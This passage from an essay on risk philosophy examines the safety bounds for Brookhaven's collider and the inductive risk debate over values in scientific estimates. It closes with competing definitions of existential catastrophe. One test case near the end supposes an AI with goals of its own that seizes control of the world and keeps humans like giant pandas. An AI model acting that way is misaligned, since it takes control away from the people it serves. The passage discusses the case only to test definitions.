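expected deaths. The committee's weakest bound, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000. Kent then asked whether anyone would have approved the collider if it were certain, because of some radiation hazard, to kill exactly 120 members of the public. He thought it clear that they would not, and guessed that most people would put the limit at about ten deaths or fewer.

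As with the dam, it is a value judgement to count deaths and to count each one equally. Kent also makes two value judgements about large losses. He assumes that killing N people is at least N times as bad as killing one, and that risking a disaster is at least as bad as getting the average outcome for certain. Together these imply that a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all 6 billion people is at least as bad as killing 120 people for certain. Many people would accept both assumptions, and those who especially dread large accidents would say that the gamble is much worse. But the official who gave certain rescues double weight could reject the second assumption, and think it worse to kill 120 people for certain than to expose everyone to a disaster that will almost certainly not happen.

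According to New Scientist, Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN panel, thought it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent took this as a sign that the panel understood little about risk analysis. De Rújula's objection could also be a moral one to expected loss, which Hansson and others have criticised for different reasons. Either way, someone who refuses to multiply still needs another way to decide how low a probability is low enough, and calling the bound safe does not provide one.

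Kent's next comparison was with British policy on nuclear waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the operators of a disposal site to go on reducing the risk until it was below one in a million a year for the people most exposed. The accidents in question would typically kill fewer than ten people, so Kent took five as a representative number. The policy then tolerates

10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

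expected deaths a year. Dividing by 6 billion people gives about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion, as the highest tolerable probability of killing everyone. Kent wanted the collider's risk to be well below even that.

Here the value judgement is that physicists should be as careful with the whole population as British regulators are with the neighbours of a waste site. The verdict also depends on Kent's adding up the risk over everybody, and it reverses if we apply the same policy to each person separately. Under Dar and colleagues' bound, nobody's yearly risk of dying in a strangelet disaster is above 2 in a billion, which is 500 times lower than one in a million. Kent observes that most of us ignore risks of this size, and that an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack is comparable to the bound for the whole ten years. This may satisfy people who think a policy should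 protect each individual to a certain standard. But such a policy treats a given risk to one person and the same risk to everyone at once as equally tolerable, which is hard to defend when the outcome is extinction.

Finally, Kent counted people who have not been born. He supposed that about 10¹⁰ people would be alive at any time, that each would live for 100 years, and that humanity would last for the billion years that the Earth has left. This gives

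10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷

lives, ten million times as many as the 10¹⁰ people alive at one time. Dividing 10⁻¹⁵ by ten million gives a limit of 10⁻²² a year. The calculation includes an optimistic guess about how long humanity will last, which is a matter of fact. It also gives future people the same weight as present people, which is a value judgement, though the British board had made a similar one when it required that future generations receive at least as much protection as people alive now. Kent admits that it is hard to say who bears the cost if future people never exist, a problem on which ethical theories disagree.

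### The withdrawn reassurance

The committee's first report had described two of its bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", although one of them was about 1 in 10,000. Kent wrote that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and he suspected that the committee was confused. He later guessed that the margin had seemed enormous because, if a disaster at RHIC were nearly certain, the Moon would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets and would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if the probability of disaster were only 1 in 10,000, the Moon would have produced about one, and would have had a fair chance of surviving.

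After Kent's criticism, Busza and colleagues refined the calculation, which lowered the bounds by a factor of ten, and removed the comforting phrase. They wrote, "We do not attempt to decide what is an acceptable upper limit", and said they were not trying to weigh the probability of a disaster against its severity. They also conceded that observation alone could not provide a wholly satisfactory limit, though they still found the theoretical arguments compelling. Yet they ended the revised paper by describing the probability as "negligibly small", which is a judgement that it is small enough to ignore.

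Kent accepted the revision as an adequate scientific response but was troubled by what had happened outside the journals. He understood that the government had allowed RHIC to start partly because of the first report, and in 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. Johnson found in 2016 that the laboratory had extended the programme beyond the original ten years, added copper and uranium nuclei and raised the collision rate, all without a new safety assessment. The machine made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, after 25 years of operation, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). WSHU (2026), a public radio station, puts the total at over 300 trillion collisions. Many of these were between protons or light nuclei, which add little to the risk. If all had been between gold nuclei, Dar and colleagues' limit of 10⁻¹⁹ for each would have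 allowed a total risk of about 3 in 100,000, well above the 2 in 100 million that they called safe. Johnson points out that the Earth's survival so far does not prove the collisions were harmless, because a strangelet might take years to grow.

### Kent's replies to objections

Kent accepts part of the objection that he counts the experiment's possible harm and ignores its possible benefits. A discovery at RHIC might one day save a great many lives, and the probability of that may well be higher than 10⁻¹⁵, so a risk limit that strict could be too cautious. He doesn't think the objection affects the comparison with 120 certain deaths, because people who would refuse to sacrifice 120 lives for the collider have already taken its benefits into account. Benefits can also justify a risk without making it negligible, and the laboratory's defenders had claimed that the risk was negligible. The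 American judge Richard Posner, whom Johnson quotes, weighed the collider's drawbacks against its benefits and opposed it. He thought its main purpose was to satisfy scientific curiosity, and that even a slight risk of global catastrophe was a compelling reason to stop subsidising it.

Others told Kent that such strict limits would halt science and much else. He replied that nobody had shown this, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on the collider's risk considerably. He was willing to accept that some interesting experiments might be delayed or never take place.

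People also care about things besides survival. Most of us take risks for pleasure, and perhaps humanity should too, rather than spoil its existence by worrying about remote dangers. Kent calls this arguable, but he replies that policy counts lives because people value them more widely and more strongly than almost anything else, and that nobody has found an alternative with as much support. Personal risk-taking is also an imperfect comparison, because a mountaineer mostly risks her own life and the physicists at Brookhaven would have been risking everyone's.

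The last objection is that we already face greater natural dangers. The probability of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hitting the Earth is about 10⁻⁸ a year. The impact might not kill everyone, so Kent puts the risk of extinction at between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ a year. Some people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven considered an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than this natural one. Kent questions why one risk should excuse another. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not defend itself by saying that these deaths were hardly noticeable among all other deaths. Asteroid impacts are also partly avoidable, since we could learn to deflect asteroids. But Kent acknowledges that many thoughtful people find the test reasonable.

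The table compares Dar and colleagues' bound, 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, with each of these standards.

| Standard | Highest probability allowed per year | Dar and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| British waste policy, applied to each person separately | 10⁻⁶ | 500 times lower |
| Asteroid test, higher estimate | 10⁻⁸ | 5 times lower |
| Asteroid test, lower estimate | 10⁻⁹ | 2 times higher |
| Less than one expected death in ten years | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 120 times higher |
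| British waste policy, summed over present people | 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 million times higher |
| The same, with future people included | 10⁻²² | 20 trillion times higher |

The strictest standard is 10¹⁶ times stricter than the most lenient. Most of that difference comes from whether to add up risks over people and whether to include future generations, and neither is a question of physics. The physicists were therefore making a value judgement when they used the word "safe", even though their reports read like pure physics. We would expect this from the weighing argument, but the case is weaker evidence for that argument than it appears from the table. Part of the original reassurance came from mistakes in arithmetic and probability, and the committee withdrew its phrase when Kent pointed out the problem, which is not how people usually respond to a difference in values.

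Whether a gold collision can make a negative strangelet depends on the forces between quarks, not on whether anyone cares about future generations. When Kent and the two groups disagreed about the bounds themselves, they argued about whether iron behaves like gold and how long a strangelet would last. Values may have influenced how cautious they were. Dar and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, while the committee preferred its best guesses, and Kent thought that a one-in-a-million chance of error, which scientists normally ignore, was alarming when the Earth was at stake. Some philosophers argue that values belong inside the estimate because of the consequences of error. But each bound at Brookhaven is a limit on how high the risk could be if certain assumptions hold, so the different bounds are not rival opinions about one number. People with opposite values can check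 the calculation and get the same answer.

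## Can a risk estimate avoid value judgements by giving only probabilities?

The Brookhaven committee could have left the words "negligibly small" out of its revised report and given only the numbers. Supporters of the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging what the evidence supports, think scientists can at least come close to keeping value judgements out of such numbers. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) gives a political reason for trying. Governments rely on scientific findings, and if those findings depend on experts' moral views, a few experts are helping to choose goals that the public should choose.

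The best-known argument against the ideal starts from inductive risk, the chance of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis wrongly.

### Rudner's argument

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) argued that even a scientist without prejudices would have to make value judgements. He thought it proved little that values influence which problems scientists study, or that scientists have prejudices. A defender of value-free science can accept both facts and reply that the choice of a problem comes before the science and that prejudice is a failing.

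1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Rudner notes that we would want to be much surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project physicists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable reaction, and whether any of them had consciously asked themselves this. Compton later gave an apparent answer of three in a million, but he had probably made it up.

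Step 4 can be put as arithmetic. Suppose an assessor must call an experiment either safe or unsafe, and that it will go ahead only if she calls it safe. Let p be the probability that the experiment would cause a disaster, L the cost of a missed disaster, and C the cost of a false alarm, which here means giving up a harmless experiment. The verdict "safe" has an expected cost of p × L, and the verdict "unsafe" has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. "Safe" is the cheaper verdict if p × L is less than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

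p < C / (C + L).

Let p be 1 in 100,000 and let C be 1. If L is 1,000, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 1 in 1,000, and the experiment is safe. If L is 1,000,000, the threshold is about 1 in a million, and the experiment is unsafe. The verdict changes when L reaches 99,999. Two assessors who choose values of L on opposite sides of that figure can agree about all the physics and still disagree about whether to call the experiment safe. Only the ratio of L to C matters, so doubling both doesn't change the threshold.

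The formula relies on expected loss, which some people reject as a guide to large risks. Rudner's step 4 makes only the weaker claim that a worse mistake calls for stronger evidence. The formula's threshold also falls towards zero as L grows, which leads to an objection known as "Pascal's mugging". If tiny probabilities matter, anyone could get almost any activity banned by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection and replies that people's estimates of disaster from AI are far from tiny. That reply doesn't work for a collider, because the estimated probability of disaster is very low.

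Rudner thought scientists would be more objective if they stated their value judgements precisely than if they made them without noticing.

### Reporting a probability instead

The assessor got into difficulty because she had to write "safe" or "unsafe". Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied to Rudner that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis without accepting or rejecting it.

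Jeffrey's main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Scientists have tested a sample and found no live virus, which gives some probability that the whole batch is clean. Jeffrey says that we can't tell whether this is enough to accept the hypothesis that the batch is clean, because the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 probability that the batch contains live virus. A vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys may think a contaminated batch 1,000 times as bad as a wasted one, and a doctor who wants to inoculate children may think it a million times as bad. By the threshold formula, the vet should use the batch and the doctor should discard it. A scientist who declares the batch clean therefore endangers the children, while one who rejects it by the doctor's standard makes the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If she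 instead tells both of them that the probability is 1 in 100,000, each can decide using their own view of how bad contamination would be. The problem is worse for scientific laws, since people rely on them in countless decisions with different stakes.

Jeffrey uses the example of a skater to argue that we can act on a hypothesis without accepting it. The skater thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, it is rational to step onto the ice. The skater has to put their full weight on it, but can still believe there is a 1 in 5 probability of falling in.

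Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties. It assumes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, which philosophers did not have. It also does not fit how scientists write, since textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them.

The philosopher Isaac Levi defended the value-free ideal differently. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he distinguished between deciding what to believe and deciding how to act. A doctor may believe that a batch of vaccine is clean and still refuse to inject children with it. On Levi's view, only the decision about how to act depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist deciding what to believe wants only the truth, regards all false beliefs as equally serious, and can suspend judgement if the evidence is weak.

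The 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson particle fits this description fairly well. Physicists required a signal so strong that chance alone would produce one like it about once in 3.5 million trials. No child's health depended on the answer, and their reasons were largely technical. They had searched in many places, which made a fluke in one of them more likely, and their models of the background might have been slightly wrong.

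Jeffrey's and Levi's views are incompatible, because Jeffrey's scientist never accepts a hypothesis and Levi's does. Levi also leaves open how cautious a truth-seeker should be. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, argues that anyone who forms a belief must weigh believing truths against avoiding falsehoods, and that no rule of reasoning determines how much weight to give each. He gives the example of Barry Marshall, who suspected in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, while most doctors blamed acid. The evidence was equivocal, but Marshall's research funding was about to run out and he had much to gain from being right, so he was readier to believe it than his colleagues were. He swallowed a vial of the bacteria, fell ill, and later shared a Nobel Prize. Magnus thinks that both Marshall and his cautious colleagues acted responsibly, given what each stood to gain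 or lose.

An estimate of extinction risk is already a probability, so Jeffrey's reply suits it better than Levi's. The later dispute has mostly been about whether a scientist can produce and report a probability without making the value judgements that Rudner described.

### Whether anyone has to accept the probability

Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. This raises the question of whether the scientist then needs a probability for the probability, and another for that one.

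In an ordinary experiment such a regress is usually short. A toxicologist who suspects that a colleague has misread some tissue samples can estimate how likely that is and adjust her figure, and further doubts will soon stop changing it noticeably. Having a credence also doesn't require accepting a claim about it. Someone can be 90 per cent sure that it will rain without first concluding that they are 90 per cent sure. In *Inductive risk*, Dressel argues that inductive risk does not force an idealised Bayesian scientist to make moral or political value judgements.

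Rudner's point applies more strongly to publishing a number than to having one. Scientists must decide when they have checked a figure enough to publish it. More checking takes time and money, but an error could lead to deaths, so it is reasonable to check an estimate of extinction risk more carefully than an estimate of defective belt buckles. Values therefore affect when the assessor publishes "1 in 100,000", but they give her no reason to change it to 1 in 50,000.

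### Choices made while producing the data

The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 by looking at what scientists do before they have a result. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause liver cancer in rats. Pathologists examining slides of liver tissue have to decide whether to count borderline slides as cancer, which leads to more false alarms, or as healthy, which misses more real harm.

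Suppose a laboratory gives dioxin to 100 rats and none to another 100. In the dosed group, 18 rats clearly have cancer and 12 are borderline. In the other group, 12 clearly have cancer and 3 are borderline. If borderline cases count as cancer, the comparison is 30 against 15, and there is only about a 0.6 per cent chance of a gap that large if dioxin has no effect. If they count as healthy, the comparison is 18 against 12, and the chance is about 12 per cent. By the common convention that a result is significant if this chance is below 5 per cent, only a pathologist who counts borderline cases as cancer has found a danger. A Bayesian's final probability will also depend on which count is used.

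However, the laboratory can publish both counts and give each borderline slide a probability of being cancerous. If that probability is one half, the expected numbers are 24 and 13.5. Parker explains in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited* that, according to this reply, scientists should account for a method's known tendency to err when they assign probabilities. It should then no longer matter whether the pathologist was more afraid of cancer or of needless regulation.

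The correction is harder to make when nobody knows which way a method errs. In *The Role of Values in Expert Reasoning*, Douglas discusses how toxicologists infer the effects of small doses from the effects of large ones. Some assume a threshold below which a chemical does no harm, because the body can defend itself. Others draw a straight line down to zero, because in a large population somebody's defences will always be weakened. Suppose a dose of 100 units gives cancer to 10 per cent of people. On the straight-line model, a dose of 1 unit gives cancer to 0.1 per cent, or 1,000 people in a million. On the threshold model, it may give cancer to nobody. Douglas argues that neither model is clearly simpler or better at explaining the data. The straight-line model is generally safer for public health, and the threshold model is less likely to impose needless costs on industry, so she thinks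 experts may choose between them by asking which error would be worse.

Scientists may also decline to choose between assumptions. A toxicologist can report 1,000 cases under one assumption and none under the other, and say how credible she finds each. If she finds them equally credible, the expected number is 500. This works because there are only two assumptions and everyone can see the choice between them.

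### Choices built into models

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate models defeat Jeffrey's ideal because they contain a great many choices, and nobody can see all of them. In Parker's reconstruction of the argument, researchers often derive probabilities of future warming from the spread of results across several models. That spread depends on past decisions, such as which physical process to add to a model next and how to represent it. The evidence often did not determine these decisions, and Winsberg thinks modellers then made them according to social values, such as giving priority to predicting surface temperature or preferring one kind of error to another. Many people made these decisions over decades, and the effects interact, so nobody today can work out how different priorities would have changed the probabilities.

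Parker objects that modellers may settle an open question for practical reasons rather than by appeal to values. A team may add a process to its model because it already has the code or an expert on the subject, or because a leading laboratory has just added it. A modeller who acts on such reasons need not have any view about which error would do more harm to society. Betz makes a similar point by supposing that a scientist rolls a die to settle an arbitrary choice, in which case it is hard to say what moral view the scientist has adopted.

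Parker also limits what Winsberg's argument could establish. Everyone accepts that values influence which evidence exists, because people investigate what they care about. The value-free ideal concerns what scientists conclude from the evidence they have. Winsberg claims that in climate science, the influence of values on which evidence exists can no longer be separated from their influence on conclusions, because the models are shaped by earlier priorities and are also used to interpret the evidence.

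Expert judgement can vary from person to person for other reasons too. Majszak points out in *Beyond values* that climate scientists also depend on intuition and on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully explain. The latest climate models disagree about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate reorganises itself, often abruptly. When researchers asked experts how likely various tipping points were, the experts had to use their own judgement to combine model results, data and theory. Their answers were personal, but this process doesn't require preferring one outcome to another. Two experts on extinction may likewise give different probabilities because their intuitions differ, even if they share the same evidence and values.

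### Coarse scales

Parker's second objection to Winsberg is that precise probabilities of climate change imply more knowledge than anyone has. Nobody understands the climate well enough to justify a probability of 0.38 over 0.37. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, often uses words with fixed ranges instead. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 per cent, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1 per cent. A modelling decision that moved a probability from 73 to 76 per cent would not change the word, so any values behind the decision would have less influence on the report.

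But coarse scales can also introduce value judgements. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers have to make value judgements partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. For example, if a scientist's credence wavers between 89 and 91 per cent and she has to choose between "likely" and "very likely", the evidence doesn't settle which word to use. She may reasonably ask whether it would be worse to alarm people too much or too little, which is the question Rudner said scientists could not avoid. So a coarse scale makes values matter less in the middle of a category but more near its edges.

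The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", would be far too wide for extinction. It covers probabilities of both 1 in 200 and 1 in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, the first means 40 million expected deaths and the second means 8. The IPCC's ranges suit decisions about floods and harvests, for which the difference between 0.5 per cent and nearly zero may not matter much. Anyone who designs a scale has to decide which differences are worth reporting, and that depends on what is at stake.

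### Hedged statements

Betz thinks that critics assume too quickly that scientists must choose one model, one number or one word. Scientists can give a range, say what follows if a certain assumption is true, or say only that an outcome is consistent with what they know. *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* finds similar hedges in what the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said about COVID-19, such as that infection in a vaccinated person "may" increase immunity. Betz argues that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as well established as the facts that policymakers already rely on without worrying about inductive risk, such as that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. At worst, scientists can say with certainty that they don't know.

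Douglas, whom Betz quotes, objected that even a statement of uncertainty may be inaccurate, and that calling the remaining doubt unimportant is always a moral judgement. Betz replies that this kind of doubt applies to everything, including the claim that the Earth is not a disc, and does not matter in practice.

For most policies Betz is surely right, but extinction is an unusual case. Suppose the safety of an experiment depends on a claim that has a 1 in a million chance of being false, and everyone would die if it were. Nobody would delay a power station because of an equally small doubt about whether coal burns, but here that doubt means 8,000 expected deaths. Whether a claim is certain enough "for all practical purposes" therefore depends on the decision it is used for. Scientists could weaken the claim further and say only that a disaster is consistent with what they know, but this is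 true of almost any activity and would not help a government decide.

Frank takes a middle position in *Making Uncertainties Explicit*. He argues that scientists can achieve Jeffrey's ideal, but only if their choices of method add very little uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, and neither they nor the decision-makers are likely to misunderstand or manipulate the figures. The batch of vaccine could meet both conditions, since a laboratory can test thousands of samples and learn how often its tests fail. Frank thinks that climate science doesn't meet them. Estimates of extinction risk are even further from meeting them, because there are no past human extinctions to check a method against, and doubt about the method can be much larger than the probability it produces.

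### The chance that the argument is wrong

If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, how probable should its readers think the catastrophe is? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answer that the report gives only the probability on condition that its argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

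P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 probability. The formula gives

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶.

The total is about one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's figure. The expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Nearly all of the total comes from the chance of a flaw. If better data lowered the calculated figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about 0.1 per cent, but halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. If the argument for that figure also had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, with the same consequences,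 the total would still be about one in a million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a study which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, and other fields may have different rates. Ord and colleagues also count about 30 steps in Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing at least one.

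An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its calculations, and Ord and colleagues give an example of each. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that it was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody then knew about radioactivity, which keeps it warm. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left one reaction out of their model. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones. The bomb is the most worrying example, since its designers were experts in a hard science and knew how much was at stake.

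Doubt about an estimate as small as one in a billion tends to raise it, because almost any other probability is higher. An estimate of 10 per cent would hardly change in either direction, since a flaw could make the true probability lower as easily as higher. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two risks cancel out. They also calculate that even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are mistaken and readers should take the report's figure at face value, the estimate becomes (0.9 × 10⁻⁹) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶), or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the original.

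No one can remove the chance of a flaw entirely, but a second argument can reduce it. Like the dam's two spillway gates, two arguments are much less likely to both fail than either is to fail alone, provided that the failures are independent. Physicists defended the Large Hadron Collider in roughly this way. They argued that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep their electric charge, and that neutral, stable ones would already have destroyed certain stars. The benefit is smaller if one mistake in basic physics would undermine several of the arguments.

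The formula contains no value judgements, because it follows from the laws of probability. But there is hardly any evidence for one of its inputs, the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to have much idea what it is. A physicist could reasonably think 1 in 1,000 too high, since most errors in a safety argument would not mean the experiment is dangerous. The table varies only this probability, keeping the calculated figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000. The last column applies the threshold formula.

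| Probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability | "Safe" if a missed disaster is less than this many times as bad as a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million | 500 million |

The estimate varies by a factor of 5,000 because of a number that nobody can measure. An assessor who follows Jeffrey and Betz could publish the whole table and let readers choose a row and weigh the consequences themselves. She must still decide which rows are plausible enough to include, and if readers want a single figure, she has to use her own judgement to choose it. Her values could influence that judgement, but so could her intuition or a colleague's habit of writing 1 in 1,000 when in doubt.

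Setting a limit on expected deaths makes it easier to see where values enter. Ord and colleagues suppose that people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the overall probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million to meet that limit. If the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent, and they knew of no good argument that it was. The limit of 1,000 deaths is a value judgement. The other numbers are credences, and someone who would tolerate no deaths could agree with all of them.

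### Setting a standard of evidence and replacing evidence

Douglas accepts that experts' values may play an "indirect role", in which they help to determine how much evidence is enough. She rejects a "direct role", in which values serve as reasons for believing a claim, as if they were evidence. The authorities who punished Galileo, for example, rejected his claim about the Earth's motion because they did not want it to be true, rather than merely asking for stronger evidence. Stalin's government made the opposite mistake when it accepted the biologist Trofim Lysenko's theory of inheritance because it found the theory politically attractive.

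Magnus makes the distinction more exact by separating the value of holding a belief from the value of what the belief is about. A patient may think it would be good to believe that she has cancer if she does, because she could then get treatment, and this can help her decide how much testing to ask for. She may also think it would be bad to have cancer, but that has no bearing on whether she has it.

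An assessor who asks for a second independent argument because extinction would be so terrible is using her values to set a standard of evidence. A laboratory director who chooses the last row of the table because he wants his experiment to go ahead is using his values to replace evidence, and so is an assessor who enters a higher probability than she believes, to be safe. Suppose she thinks the probability of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 1,000 but enters 1 in 10, which raises the overall figure from one in a million to about 1 in 10,000. A minister who thinks a missed disaster is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of about 1 in 100,000, so she would allow the experiment on the assessor's honest figure but bans it on the inflated one. The badness of extinction has been counted twice, in the assessor's probability and in the minister's threshold, and neither the evidence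 nor the minister's own values support her decision.

Douglas suggests a way to detect this kind of bias. Experts who use values only to decide how much evidence they need will change their minds as evidence comes in, and can say what evidence would persuade them. The test works well for dioxins, because researchers can run more experiments on rats. It is much weaker for extinction, because little new evidence arrives and an assessor may not know whether she wrote 1 in 1,000 because she believed it or because she was being cautious. Ord and colleagues recommend that one team try to assess a risk objectively while another tries to show that it is real, and that the two then repeatedly criticise each other's work. If the teams' estimates still differ by a factor of 1,000 after this, publishing only one of them would be misleading.

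## What has to be lost for an event to count as extinction or existential catastrophe?

Somebody has to choose an event before anyone can estimate its probability. At Brookhaven the choice was easy, because a strangelet that consumed the Earth would have killed everyone. Many estimates of this century's dangers are for existential catastrophe, which means extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of what humanity's future could have been worth. Applying the second half of that definition requires some view of what makes a future worth having. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what the bracketed words, which come from Samuel Marks, could refer to.

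### Four definitions

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys the definitions that philosophers have proposed or might propose. The main candidates are these:

1. Extinction, with no human survivors.
2. The early end of intelligent life that began on Earth, or a drastic and lasting loss of its "potential for desirable future development". The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this definition in 2013.
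3. The destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as Ord (2020) puts it in *The Precipice*.
4. The loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, which is the average value of all the ways the future might go, weighted by their probabilities.

Greaves thinks plain extinction is the wrong event for most purposes. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early. And if our descendants evolve into a new species, *Homo sapiens* will disappear without anything bad happening. She therefore amends the first definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. The amended definition still leaves out outcomes that worry the same researchers just as much. A nuclear war could leave a small population living at subsistence level for good, a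 dictatorship could take permanent control of the world, or a hotter climate could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

The second and third definitions include such outcomes, but they depend on what "potential" means. Greaves concludes that, properly understood, it amounts to expected value. She imagines a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1 per cent chance of falling and will otherwise last until humanity dies out. If "potential" meant the best future still possible, humanity would have lost none of it, because that future could still happen if the dictatorship fell.

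In its simplest form, the fourth definition makes an event C an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where V is the value of the future, X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and α is a large fraction. Put the value of the future at 0 if humanity dies out now and at 100 on average as things stand, and let α be 0.9. An event then counts if it brings the average below 10. If the dictatorship's fall would restore a future worth 100, and its survival would make the future worth nothing, the average under the dictatorship is 0.01 × 100 = 1, so it counts easily.

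Some of the choices in this definition have nothing to do with morals. Greaves uses expected value partly because helping a stranger across a road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to a dictatorship a century later, and it would be odd to call the help a catastrophe. She also considers a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. When people find out, they expect much less of the future, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe under the simple formula. Greaves prefers a version based on what the discovery would cause, which is very little because the dictators have already done the damage.

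Other choices are harder to make without values. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but says that 50 per cent would also be reasonable, and any cut-off ignores losses below it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 per cent worse at all times. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Someone who considered only the probability of existential catastrophe would choose the world government, even though it lowers the expected value.

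Most importantly, someone has to supply V. Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts, and premature extinction is the only definition in her survey that clearly qualifies.

### Three test cases

In the first case, people gradually stop having children, and conscious machines that they have built take over. The last human dies peacefully, and the machines flourish for millions of years.

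In the second, the survivors of a war form a fair and stable society of farmers that lasts a million years and never industrialises again.

In the third case, from *Beyond Existential Risk*, an AI with goals of its own takes control of the world and creates a future of almost no value, but conserves human beings as we conserve giant pandas.

| Is it a catastrophe of this kind? | Thriving successors | No return to industry | Alive but powerless |
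|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Bostrom's definition | No, if the machines' development is desirable | Yes | Yes |
| Ord's definition | No, if "humanity" includes the machines | Depends on what our potential is | Yes |
| Loss of most expected value | Depends on what the machines' lives are worth | Depends on what the farmers' lives are worth | Yes, unless mere survival is worth a good deal |

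The definitions differ most over the farmers. Bostrom's 2013 paper explains "desirable" in terms of technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. On this account, a society that never reaches technological maturity has suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord's position is less clear. Chivers, reviewing *The Precipice* in The Spectator, says its vision of our potential includes a future in which we "simply live in harmony" with the Earth for a billion years. But Ord also warns against a "desired dystopia" in which people completely renounce further technological progress.

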